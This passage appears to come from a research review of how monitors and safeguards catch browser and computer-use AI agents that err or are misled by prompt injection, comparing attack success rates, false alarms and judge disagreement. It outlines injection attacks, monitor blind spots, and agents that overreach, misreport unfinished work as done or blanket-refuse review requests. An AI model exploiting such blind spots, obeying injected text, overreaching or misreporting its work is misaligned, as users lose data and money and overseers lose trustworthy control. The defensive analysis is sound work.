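This doesn't show that a sequence monitor would have done better, because the researchers didn't test one. Many of the dangers came from the state of the computer rather than the order of the steps. One task was to clear the user's YouTube history, and the unsafe shortcut also deleted the history of other websites. A monitor could spot this danger from the request and the current screen if it could recognize what the shortcut would do.

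### Finding the risky step

A monitor may correctly judge that a sequence is risky without identifying where it went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 596 sequences from tool-using agents, averaging 24 steps. No one attacks the agents, but they make mistakes such as booking a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison. The table shows the main results on the 536 synthetic sequences, as F1 scores out of 100.

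| What the model had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the sequence is risky | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps, within three steps either way | 59 | 90 |
| Find them and name the exact type of mistake | 37 | 73 |

The best score on the hardest task was just under 37, although Claude Opus 4.6 reached 37.9 in a separate run without extended reasoning. Part of the difficulty is choosing among 12 types of mistake. Finding the step is easier, but the score of 59 allows a generous margin of three steps. In a 24-step sequence, a random guess would fall that close to a particular risky step about a quarter of the time.

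A live monitor needs to identify which step is harmful because it has to act before that step runs. If it flags the wrong step, it may block a harmless action and allow the dangerous one.

If a monitor flags a 200-step task without saying where the problem is, the human reviewer has to read all of it or guess where to look. If the monitor points to the wrong step, the reviewer may find nothing wrong there and dismiss a correct alarm. The reviewer also needs to know the type of mistake, since a wrong recipient and a skipped confirmation need different corrections.

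Wang and colleagues also ended each risky sequence just after its first risky action, which is closer to the input a live monitor gets. The best score for deciding whether a sequence was risky fell from 80 to 64, and the general-purpose models classified too many risky sequences as safe. A complete record probably makes the judgment easier because later steps reveal the consequences. The scores aren't fully comparable, since half of the shortened sequences were risky, compared with three-quarters of the complete ones.

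Raising a model's reasoning setting didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 73 on overall detection at the low setting and 69 at the high one.

Some disagreement about where a task went wrong may be unavoidable. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that, in all three settings tested, automated judges agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the process being more subjective to judge.

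### Acting early or being sure

Early in a task, a monitor has little evidence but can still prevent most of the harm. A later judgment can be more certain, but by then the agent may already have done the harm, for example by sending an email.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) quantify this choice in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They build a state machine from records of past tasks. Each kind of action, such as searching or editing, becomes a state, and the machine stores how often one kind follows another. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, this gives 25 states. A monitor follows a new task through the machine and raises an alarm if the agent loops too much.

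The table shows how the results change with the looping threshold. The false alarm rates are estimates calculated from the other figures and the agent's overall failure rate of 84.3%.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Precision | Estimated false alarm rate | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 72% | 39% of the way through |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 37% | 47% |
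| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% | 59% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor's precision is 86.4%, barely above the 84.3% that flagging every run would give. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail. The monitor would flag 718 of those, but also 113 of the 157 successes. If only 10% of runs failed and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, precision would be about 12%.

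The highest threshold is more useful if false alarms cause serious problems, but it misses almost nine in ten failures. It raised no false alarms in only about 63 successful test runs, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

These failures are unsuccessful coding tasks, not dangerous actions, and looping doesn't indicate failure in the same way on the web. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 loops on average against 6.4), because exploring a website often means going back. A monitor that stopped agents for looping would therefore stop the wrong ones. A classifier that used other features from the state machine identified failed WebArena runs better, with an AUC of 90%, but it had the complete record of each run.

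The right threshold depends on what an alarm does. Cho and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for stopping an agent automatically and the loosest for alerting a person. The second suggestion is doubtful, because a person who receives alarms on 72% of successful runs will soon stop reading them.

When to pause also depends on what is at stake. If an action has probability *p* of causing harm that would cost *H*, and an interruption costs *C*, pausing is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*. Suppose an interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of time. Before a nonrefundable $600 purchase, the monitor should pause if the chance of a mistake is above roughly 0.08%. For a mistake that would cost $5 to fix, it should pause only above 10%. A browser monitor could therefore wait for more evidence while the agent reads public pages and become much stricter just before the agent submits a payment.

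Timing a monitor's alarm well is hard in practice. Pramod and colleagues count a first alarm as timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

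The monitors that judged the agent's actions got the timing right in only 33–50% of harmful tasks, and these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, but it interrupts the agent before the agent has done anything wrong and gives a reviewer little evidence to judge. Counting alarms up to four messages early as correct raised the scores by 14–27 percentage points. The low scores may therefore understate how much harm these monitors could prevent.

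The monitor from He and colleagues had the opposite problem on desktop tasks. It detected 23 of 24 cases of drift, but 15 of those alarms came after the drift had begun. The delay was typically one step, in which a browser agent could click "Send".

Some tests score early and late alarms the same. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MobileRisk, a set of 204 phone sequences, half of them unsafe, with a label for the first unsafe step. A monitor that places this step at *t* when it is really at *t*\* scores max(0, 1 − |*t* − *t*\*|/*B*), where *B* is the error at which the score reaches zero. If *B* is five steps, an alarm two steps early and one two steps late both score 0.6, although only the early one would help stop an unsafe payment.

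### What length does

Long records can make a monitor flag everything as suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used an agent that reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They lengthened the records with extra email and file searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and planted violations in half of the records. In one violation, the agent pays an address with one wrong letter. In another, it splits a forbidden $9,500 transfer into three payments of $3,100.

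Models rated each record's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. For some kinds of violation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated harmful records moderately higher than harmless ones when the records were shorter. Above 50,000 tokens, this difference almost disappeared, and in records over 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated harmless records as more suspicious than harmful ones. A browser agent that adds 2,000 tokens per action would reach 50,000 tokens after 25 actions.

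The researchers had more success when one model listed the relevant facts and another judged only the list. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. But the model making the list had separate instructions for each kind, which told it what to look for. A real monitor wouldn't be told in advance whether to check for a misspelt address or a split payment. The neutral list also sometimes made a harmful pattern look innocent. All the models were from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families, and newer ones may handle long records better.

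Recordings of phone screens gave a similar result. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write notes on each step and then judge the notes together. On 116 recordings of Android tasks, this method scored an F1 of 83 for deciding whether the agent had completed the task. An existing method that judged the recording in one pass scored 62. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores were 76 and 75, so the notes seem to help weaker models most.

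The notes helped less with safety. The safety version scored an F1 of about 70 on MobileRisk, where flagging every sequence would score 67. It also didn't receive the user's request, so it could not determine what the user had authorised.

Notes and summaries can also omit a decisive detail. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a phone agent that had to choose a park. A map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose, yet two of three automated judges accepted the result. In a web task, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the page's underlying text showed that the agent was on the wrong page and some prices were over the limit. A judge that looked only at the last few screens would have missed the closer park, and one that relied on screenshots could have missed the prices. Sun and colleagues' system has an option to sample screens at regular intervals, which saves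 work but may skip an important screen.

A running total avoids rereading the whole sequence, but it can raise false alarms on long tasks. The sequences in He and colleagues' tests averaged only 7.9 steps. If each step of a harmless task scored a deviation of 0.1, their monitor's total would be about 0.48 after eight steps, below the limit of 0.65, but would cross the limit at step 23. The monitor did almost as well on sequences of 11 or more steps as on shorter ones, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on a browser task with 100 actions.

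Checking every step also costs money and takes time. The monitor from He and colleagues used about 3,900 tokens per step on desktop tasks, or 37,000 for a task of fewer than ten steps. Pramod and colleagues had most of their models score each message five times and averaged the scores. At that rate, a 30-action task would require 150 model requests. If the agent had to wait two seconds for approval of each action, the same task would take a minute longer.

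The state machine avoids nearly all of this computing time, since it can process a complete record in 0.006 milliseconds. It is this fast because it reduces each action to its type, so it cannot distinguish a refund for the right jacket from a refund for the wrong one.

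## Can monitors catch an agent misled by a web page?

If a web page or email contains text meant to mislead an agent, a monitor can step in when the agent reads the text or when it tries to act on it. Companies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate often reflects the combined effect of three defences.

Suppose an email in the refund user's mailbox tells the agent to forward a bank statement. A well-trained model would ignore the instruction. A page detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, would flag the email as a likely attack. An action check would stop the agent from forwarding the statement, because the user asked only for a refund.

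These defences have different weaknesses. A model's resistance to attacks can change with each new release. A page detector has to recognise the attack in the text, which attackers can keep rewriting. An action check doesn't have to recognise the attack, but it can't do much about one that stays within the user's request. For example, if hidden text in a listing makes the agent recommend a worse apartment, the agent takes no unusual action for the check to catch.

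Products also respond differently when a page detector flags something. Operator's monitor paused the task, and Chrome's classifier blocks actions based on the flagged content. In Claude in Chrome, the probe adds a warning and Claude decides whether to check with the user, so the probe helps only if the model acts on the warning.

### Operator's page monitor

OpenAI's figures for Operator date from January 2025, but they are unusually useful because they show the model's results separately from the monitor's and include false alarms.

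OpenAI first tested the model on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no defences, 47% with only written instructions to the model, and 23% with the final model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the page monitor caught.

In a separate test of 77 attacks, the monitor missed one, a detection rate of 99%. OpenAI describes the missed attack as a borderline case that didn't mislead Operator, so no attack in that set got past both the monitor and the agent.

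The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms are independent, a 50-screen task has about a 15% chance of at least one (1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁵⁰). A user who is watching can tolerate this, but false alarms would often stall a task left unattended.

False alarms would also greatly outnumber real ones. If one screen in 10,000 held an attack, only about 3% of the monitor's pauses would be for actual attacks, as calculated earlier. A user who has dismissed 30 false warnings in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

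The 99% detection rate also depended on updating the monitor for newly discovered attacks. After one testing session revealed new attacks, OpenAI needed a day to raise the rate from 79% to 99%.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the pilot in August 2025. The table shows the main results.

| Published | Attacks | Model | No safeguards | With safeguards |
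|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Harder set from professional attackers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes only) |
| August 2026 | Same harder set | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (probes and action check) |

Anthropic ran the August 2025 test with the agent acting on its own, a mode it did not recommend to users at the time. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk. In November, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

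These rates matter more if an agent encounters attacks often. Suppose again that one screen in 10,000 contains an attack and that a task takes 50 screens. About 0.5% of tasks would then involve an attack. At a success rate of 11.2%, an attacker would succeed in roughly one task in 1,800, or about once a year for someone who gives the agent five tasks a day. At 1.4%, that person would experience a successful attack about once in eight years, but a million such users would still experience about 350 a day.

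In the table's two rows for Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time on one test set and 16.7% on another, both with the safeguards available in November 2025. The last column therefore does not show a steady fall from 11.2% to zero.

The most important difference between the tests is the attacks. The November attacker combined techniques already known to work, while professional attackers supplied the newer set. Anthropic also changed how it counted attacks. From November on, it included only those the model saw, because an agent sometimes never opens the page that contains the attack. The model's settings also affect the results. In a later test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when it reasoned at length before acting and 17.8% when it didn't.

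Anthropic also retired its early test set when its newer models became too good for it. It reports that no attack in the set succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or an action check.

In November, the improved safeguards for Opus 4.5 prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On the harder set, probes prevented only about one in 20. A page detector trained on known attacks may offer little protection against a skilled person who writes new ones. Anthropic has since retrained its probes, so current versions may do better.

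With both probes and the action check, no attacks from the same harder set succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

### How much the model contributes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers 129 browser environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Anthropic chose environments where the agent would always see the attack. "Auto mode" here means probes plus the action check. All the models in the table reasoned before acting.

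| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The best evidence that monitors can catch an agent misled by a web page comes from the Opus 4.8 results. Without safeguards, about 406 of 1,290 attacks succeeded, or nearly a third, while only one succeeded with auto mode. With Sonnet 5, only about 12 attacks succeeded without safeguards, so there were few for the monitors to catch.

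A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, but attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. A company that upgrades the model behind a browser agent could make the agent easier to attack, and would then depend much more on its monitors.

The browser results don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the action check, but Anthropic tested the probes alone in other settings. In coding, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.0% to 2.1%. When the model worked from a computer screen, they cut it only from 7.1% to 5.1%. If probes perform similarly in a browser, the action check must have stopped many of the remaining attacks.

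Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action check independently, since the probes examine incoming content and the action check examines outgoing actions. This is a good reason to use both, but some attacks could get past both by looking routine. For example, a request to include the customer's date of birth on the refund form reads like ordinary customer service, and the resulting action looks like part of the task.

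An attacker may also get more than one try. With ten tries, an attacker would have succeeded at least once in 9% of environments against Opus 5 and 7% against Sonnet 5. The gap in individual attempts was much larger, with about four times as many succeeding against Opus 5, but those successes were concentrated in a few environments.

VentureBeat reports a more extreme case from Anthropic's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on screen-based computer tasks. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker's cumulative chance of success would exceed 99% after 24 tries. The observed rates were lower even after 200, which suggests that some scenarios resisted every attempt while others were easy to break. An average success rate is therefore a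 poor guide to how safe any particular task is.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare its agents with OpenAI's in July 2026. The test used the companies' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, connected to a browser through the same software. It didn't include the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension, so it is only indirect evidence about the extensions.

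Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and kept them secret from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic published the results:

| Agent | Without the automated check | With the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
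| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For Claude, almost all the protection came from the model. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode can't have stopped more than those two. The result is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence that auto mode works.

OpenAI's Auto-review prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Out of 720 attempts, about 137 succeeded without it and 42 with it. It examines only requests to cross a boundary, which may explain some of the attacks it missed.

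Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. This could have made the test harder for Claude, because attacks that work on one model may also work on its successors. But Anthropic trains new models on attacks that worked on its older ones, so the newer models may have been well prepared for attacks of this type. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

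### What 0 of 720 rules out

A success rate of zero in a test doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, that is about 0.4%.

The 720 attempts weren't fully independent, because each scenario appeared ten times. If a model that resists an attack once nearly always resists it again, the test is closer to 72 separate trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4%. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 2% for the 129 browser environments. The results therefore rule out a failure rate on attacks of this kind as high as the 11.2% from 2025, but not one of 1%.

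Even a very low attack success rate can matter because one malicious page can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents read a page whose attack works 0.4% of the time, the attack would mislead 400 of them.

These limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The attackers had not adapted their methods to the newer models or to auto mode, as a determined criminal would try to do. Anthropic's system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", but it also notes that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection if they try repeatedly.

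The definition of success also leaves out subtler manipulation. If hidden text in a review led an agent to pick a worse hotel, that would probably not count as a failure, since a user can usually cancel the booking.

None of these attack success rates measures how often the defences interfere with harmless pages. A system that blocked every action would also score zero. OpenAI's earlier figure of 46 false alarms on 13,704 screens is still more informative about this than any of the newer results.

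Anthropic's result of zero in the browser test is a large improvement, which The Decoder called "a big deal", but it covers only the attacks in the test. Operator's monitor needed an update before it could reliably catch newly discovered attacks.

### The newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in September 2026. OpenAI reports that indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

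These attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Astra may therefore do better against GPT-Red than against an unfamiliar attacker. Results from Gray Swan, an outside security company, are consistent with this. Given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time.

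Anthropic used a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks and reports 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on that selection and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so the scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra are only roughly comparable. Both selections cover coding, software tools and computer use in general, not just browsing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes the new model as more resistant. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model is weaker against malicious instructions in text that users paste in.

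In the safer version of the refund task, the user finds the order number and pastes it into the request. Pasting only the number is fine, but pasting the whole email could also copy in the attacker's text. An action check may not catch the attack, because it compares the agent's actions with the user's messages, and one of those messages would now contain the malicious instruction.

### Continual testing

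If new attacks keep getting past old defences, the speed of the response matters as much as the score on any one test. OpenAI built its testing of the Atlas browser around this idea. OpenAI described the process in December 2025:

1. An AI attacker writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
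3. The attacker uses this feedback to improve the instruction, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final attack.
4. When OpenAI finds a new type of attack that works, it trains the agent to resist it and looks for improvements to the monitors and other safeguards.

OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. The attacker also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't, so OpenAI has a good chance of finding some attacks before criminals do.

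OpenAI didn't publish success or detection rates for Atlas, so it's hard to tell how much safer the process made it. The resignation-letter attack at least shows that the process can find serious problems, and that Atlas had such problems about two months after its release.

Google tests Chrome in a similar way. Parker describes automated systems that build malicious websites in an isolated environment and try to mislead the agent. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models produce variations. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, or cause lasting harm, such as stolen passwords. It measures how often attacks succeed after each engineering change and can send fixes to users quickly through Chrome's automatic updates.

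Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker acknowledges that Chrome's page classifier "cannot flag everything". Google may have good results internally, but it hasn't published the classifier's detection or false alarm rate, so outsiders can't compare the classifier with Operator's monitor.

### What outsiders found in 2026

Outside researchers kept finding attacks that worked. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June test in which the security company LayerX built a malicious page that convinced agents they were playing a game. All six products tested, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's extension, then copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. None flagged the theft as a violation of its rules.

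According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The other three companies didn't respond. The test used a harmless file, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work. But it is worrying that one new idea worked on six products.

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. Claude for Chrome was among the targets. Anthropic didn't add the action check to its Chrome extension until August, so these findings don't contradict the zeros in its tests. But they do make it more likely that someone will find an attack those tests didn't include.

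Some attacks don't need a malicious page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes research from September in which a single browser extension hijacked AI features in five products. In some demonstrations, the extension could reach files, sensors and browser data. A detector that scans web pages for hidden instructions could easily miss this attack because it comes from software the user installed.

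## What can a monitor not tell from the record of actions?

A malicious email usually makes an agent do something that has little to do with the user's request. But an agent can also cancel the wrong subscription or return the wrong jacket when there is no attack, with clicks that look just like those of a correct task. To recognize such a mistake, a monitor needs access to information that may be in the request, an email the agent read or a shop's database, or may be known only to the user.

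### Did the user agree to this?

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One example is the request "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes to colleagues. Cleaning it up might mean fixing typos, removing leftover test code or tidying the history of changes. To tidy the history, an agent may force-push, which overwrites the shared copy's history and can wipe out a colleague's work. The action seems to match the request because both concern the PR, but the user never mentioned rewriting history. An earlier approval can cause the same error. A user who once let the agent force-push to a branch nobody else used hasn't agreed to force-pushes on every branch.

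A user who types "cancel my job" clearly asks for a cancellation but doesn't specify which job. Auto mode can block the action only if the classifier detects that the agent, not the user, chose the job.

A browser user might write "sort out my subscriptions" without saying which ones or what to do with them. The request could mean listing them, cancelling the unused ones, moving to cheaper plans or replacing an expired card. Suppose the agent asks whether to cancel a newspaper, the user agrees, and the agent then cancels a cloud storage plan that nobody has opened for months. A checker would find a request about subscriptions, an action on a subscription and a recent approval of a cancellation, which together look like consent. But the user would have refused, because the plan holds the family's photos and the provider may delete them after a few weeks.

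Recognising dangerous operations isn't enough, because the same operation may be authorised in one context and not in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this with 40 scenarios, each placing the same operation in four authorisation contexts, for a total of 160 test cases. A checker that judged only the operation would give the same verdict in all four contexts.

### Why one test found 17% and another 81%

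An independent stress test ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and assessed 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test of 52 real overreaching actions.

Both figures can be right, because the tests used different cases. A person had recognised each of Anthropic's cases as overreach. The stress test concentrated on requests with unclear limits, where Anthropic had found its classifier weakest.

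The miss rate also depends on which actions a test counts. A test of the whole product would count a harmful edit in the project folder as a miss, although auto mode doesn't send such edits to the classifier. Suppose 40 of 100 dangerous actions are such edits. If the classifier misses 17% of the other 60, the product misses about 50. For the product to miss 81, the classifier would have to miss 41 of the 60, or about 68%. On these assumed numbers, unchecked edits explain part of the difference, but the ambiguous requests must also have been much harder to judge.

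Neither figure is an estimate for browser agents, but the miss rate is probably higher when a person tells an agent to "sort out" an account than when they name the subscription to cancel.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested whether a written statement of what the user had authorised helps the permission checkers in three coding products. The researchers gave each checker the same recorded actions twice, first without the statement and then with it.

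| Product | Out-of-scope actions tested | Missed without the statement | Missed with it | Authorised actions blocked without it | Blocked with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the statement, the checkers missed fewer harmful actions and blocked fewer harmless ones. A stricter checker usually misses less but blocks more harmless actions, so an improvement in both suggests that the checkers had lacked information they needed.

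A stronger model didn't provide that information. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code when the researchers sent the same requests to a better model from the same company. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests for a second look, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Wrongful blocks in a set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. (The starting figure of 10 in 24 is also well below the 67% in the table, so the exact miss rate for Claude Code is uncertain.)

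Adding tool outputs and current facts about the target didn't reliably help either. It cut wrongful blocks from 25% to 16%, but the overall miss rate stayed at about 60%. This makes sense, because facts about a storage plan can show that cancelling it is harmless but not whether the user agreed to it.

For the subscriptions, a useful statement might be: "Cancel the newspaper. List the others with their prices, but don't change them." But it's hard to get people to write one. When Yan asked people to set rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask" and put the decision off. People also can't set limits on accounts they've forgotten.

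A more restrained agent would leave the checker with less to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra made some unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's test of ambiguous tasks, even when it was given a policy on when to ask. The first result is good evidence that Astra respects clear limits, but it doesn't show that Astra can work out what is authorised when the limits are unclear.

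### Mistakes that look like normal actions

An agent can also stay within its permissions and get a detail wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents operated from screenshots. The best agents scored 98%. They lost most of the other points by misreading values on the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway.

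These scores are excellent, but the remaining errors are hard for a monitor to detect. When an agent misreads a number, it still enters a plausible value in the right box, and it doesn't pause or ask for help because it hasn't detected the mistake. Operator's early errors, such as the medication reminder with the wrong date, were similar.

Whether a monitor could do better depends on where the correct value is. The easiest case is when the user's request contains it. Zunic, in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, gives an example from Browser Use, a company that makes software for browser agents. The agent was asked to collect listings under $2,000, but at step 34 it set the price filter to $20,000. Every later step looked correct. A check that compared that one action with the request could have caught the extra zero immediately, whereas a reviewer at the end would have had to find one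 bad step among more than a hundred.

Sometimes the correct value is on a page that the agent read earlier. If the confirmation email gives order 4471 and the agent types 4417 into the refund form, the user's request can't reveal the error, because it mentions no number. A monitor that kept the email could compare the two numbers, but Anthropic's checkers can't, because they don't receive the email. Ordinary software could save the number from the email and compare it with the form, without showing a model the rest of the mailbox.

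In the two-jacket case, the record doesn't contain the correct value, so a monitor can at best detect the guess and make the agent ask. *OSWorld2.0*, a test of long computer tasks, found that agents often guessed instead of asking the user and skipped verification. They struggled most when a task depended on hidden information that they had to recover. Newer models do better on the test, so they may guess less often, but even a more skilled model can't recover a fact that the user never wrote down.

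The user can be wrong too. Someone who asks for a train on June 5 when the wedding is on June 6 will get the ticket they requested. Every automated comparison will pass, and the user will probably approve the purchase because the confirmation prompt shows the date they expected.

### Was the task done?

An agent that wrongly reports success can do harm without taking any bad action. For example, a user who believes the shop has accepted a refund request won't follow up and may miss the deadline for returns. A second model can read the record and judge whether the agent finished, but such judges disagree widely.

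Future AGI's *Evaluating Browser-Use Agents in 2026* reports that two automated judges gave very different scores to the same saved attempts by 14 agents. The agents were tested on Odysseys2, a set of 100 long tasks on live websites, each with 8 to 12 pass-or-fail checks, which Carnegie Mellon University and Browser Use released on October 27, 2026. The agents' average scores ranged from 77 to 96 under the judge from an earlier version of the test, and from 2 to 85 under the new, stricter judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94.9 under the earlier judge and 5.8 under the new one.

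The strict judge may be wrong, because its designers haven't yet validated it against human judgments. A difference of 89 points on identical attempts means that at least one judge is badly wrong about what that agent achieved, or that the two use very different criteria for success. Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools, recommends treating the ranking only as a shortlist.

Partial success makes the problem worse. GPT-6 Astra did best on Odysseys2, with an average score of 84.6, but it fully completed only 47 of the 100 tasks. If a completed task scores 100, the other 53 averaged about 71. Partial completion may be fine for a research summary, but in our refund task, an agent can pass most of the checks by finding the order, opening the form and filling it in, without requesting a refund.

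The original *Odysseys* (2026) found a single pass-or-fail verdict inadequate for long tasks. It scored its 200 tasks on an average of 6.1 criteria each, and these scores agreed better with people's judgments. *Odysseys2* suggests that listing criteria is not enough, because judges can still disagree about what satisfies each one.

Zunic gave 104 finished runs to 11 models to measure how much verdicts depend on the judge. The most lenient model passed 83.7% of the runs and the strictest 62.5%. The models unanimously passed 48 runs and failed nine, but disagreed on the other 47. In one of these, the user wanted the follower count of a top contributor in a recommended online space. The page of recommendations required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges accepted the substitution and six didn't. More evidence wouldn't have resolved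 this, because the judges disagreed about what the user would accept.

Browser Use made its judge more stable by asking for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict, running it three times and taking the median. This is sensible for comparing models, but less so for protecting a user. If two runs give scores of 96 and 98 and the third gives 10, the third may have detected a wrong filter at step 34, but the median discards its score. Zunic accepts missing a few real errors in exchange for steady scores. Before a large payment, a low outlier is a good reason to have a person review the agent's actions.

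A model judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A model judge gave the same verdict on a repeat 98.2% of the time but agreed with the test's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 tasks, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, even when it had the company's policy. A stronger judge passed six.

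A simple rule caught all 11 cases by checking whether the agent had changed the database when no change was expected. The sample is small, and the rule works only if someone has established which changes to expect. A shop can do that for its own refund agent, but with a request like "sort out my subscriptions", the monitor again has no record of which changes the user authorised.

### What never enters the record

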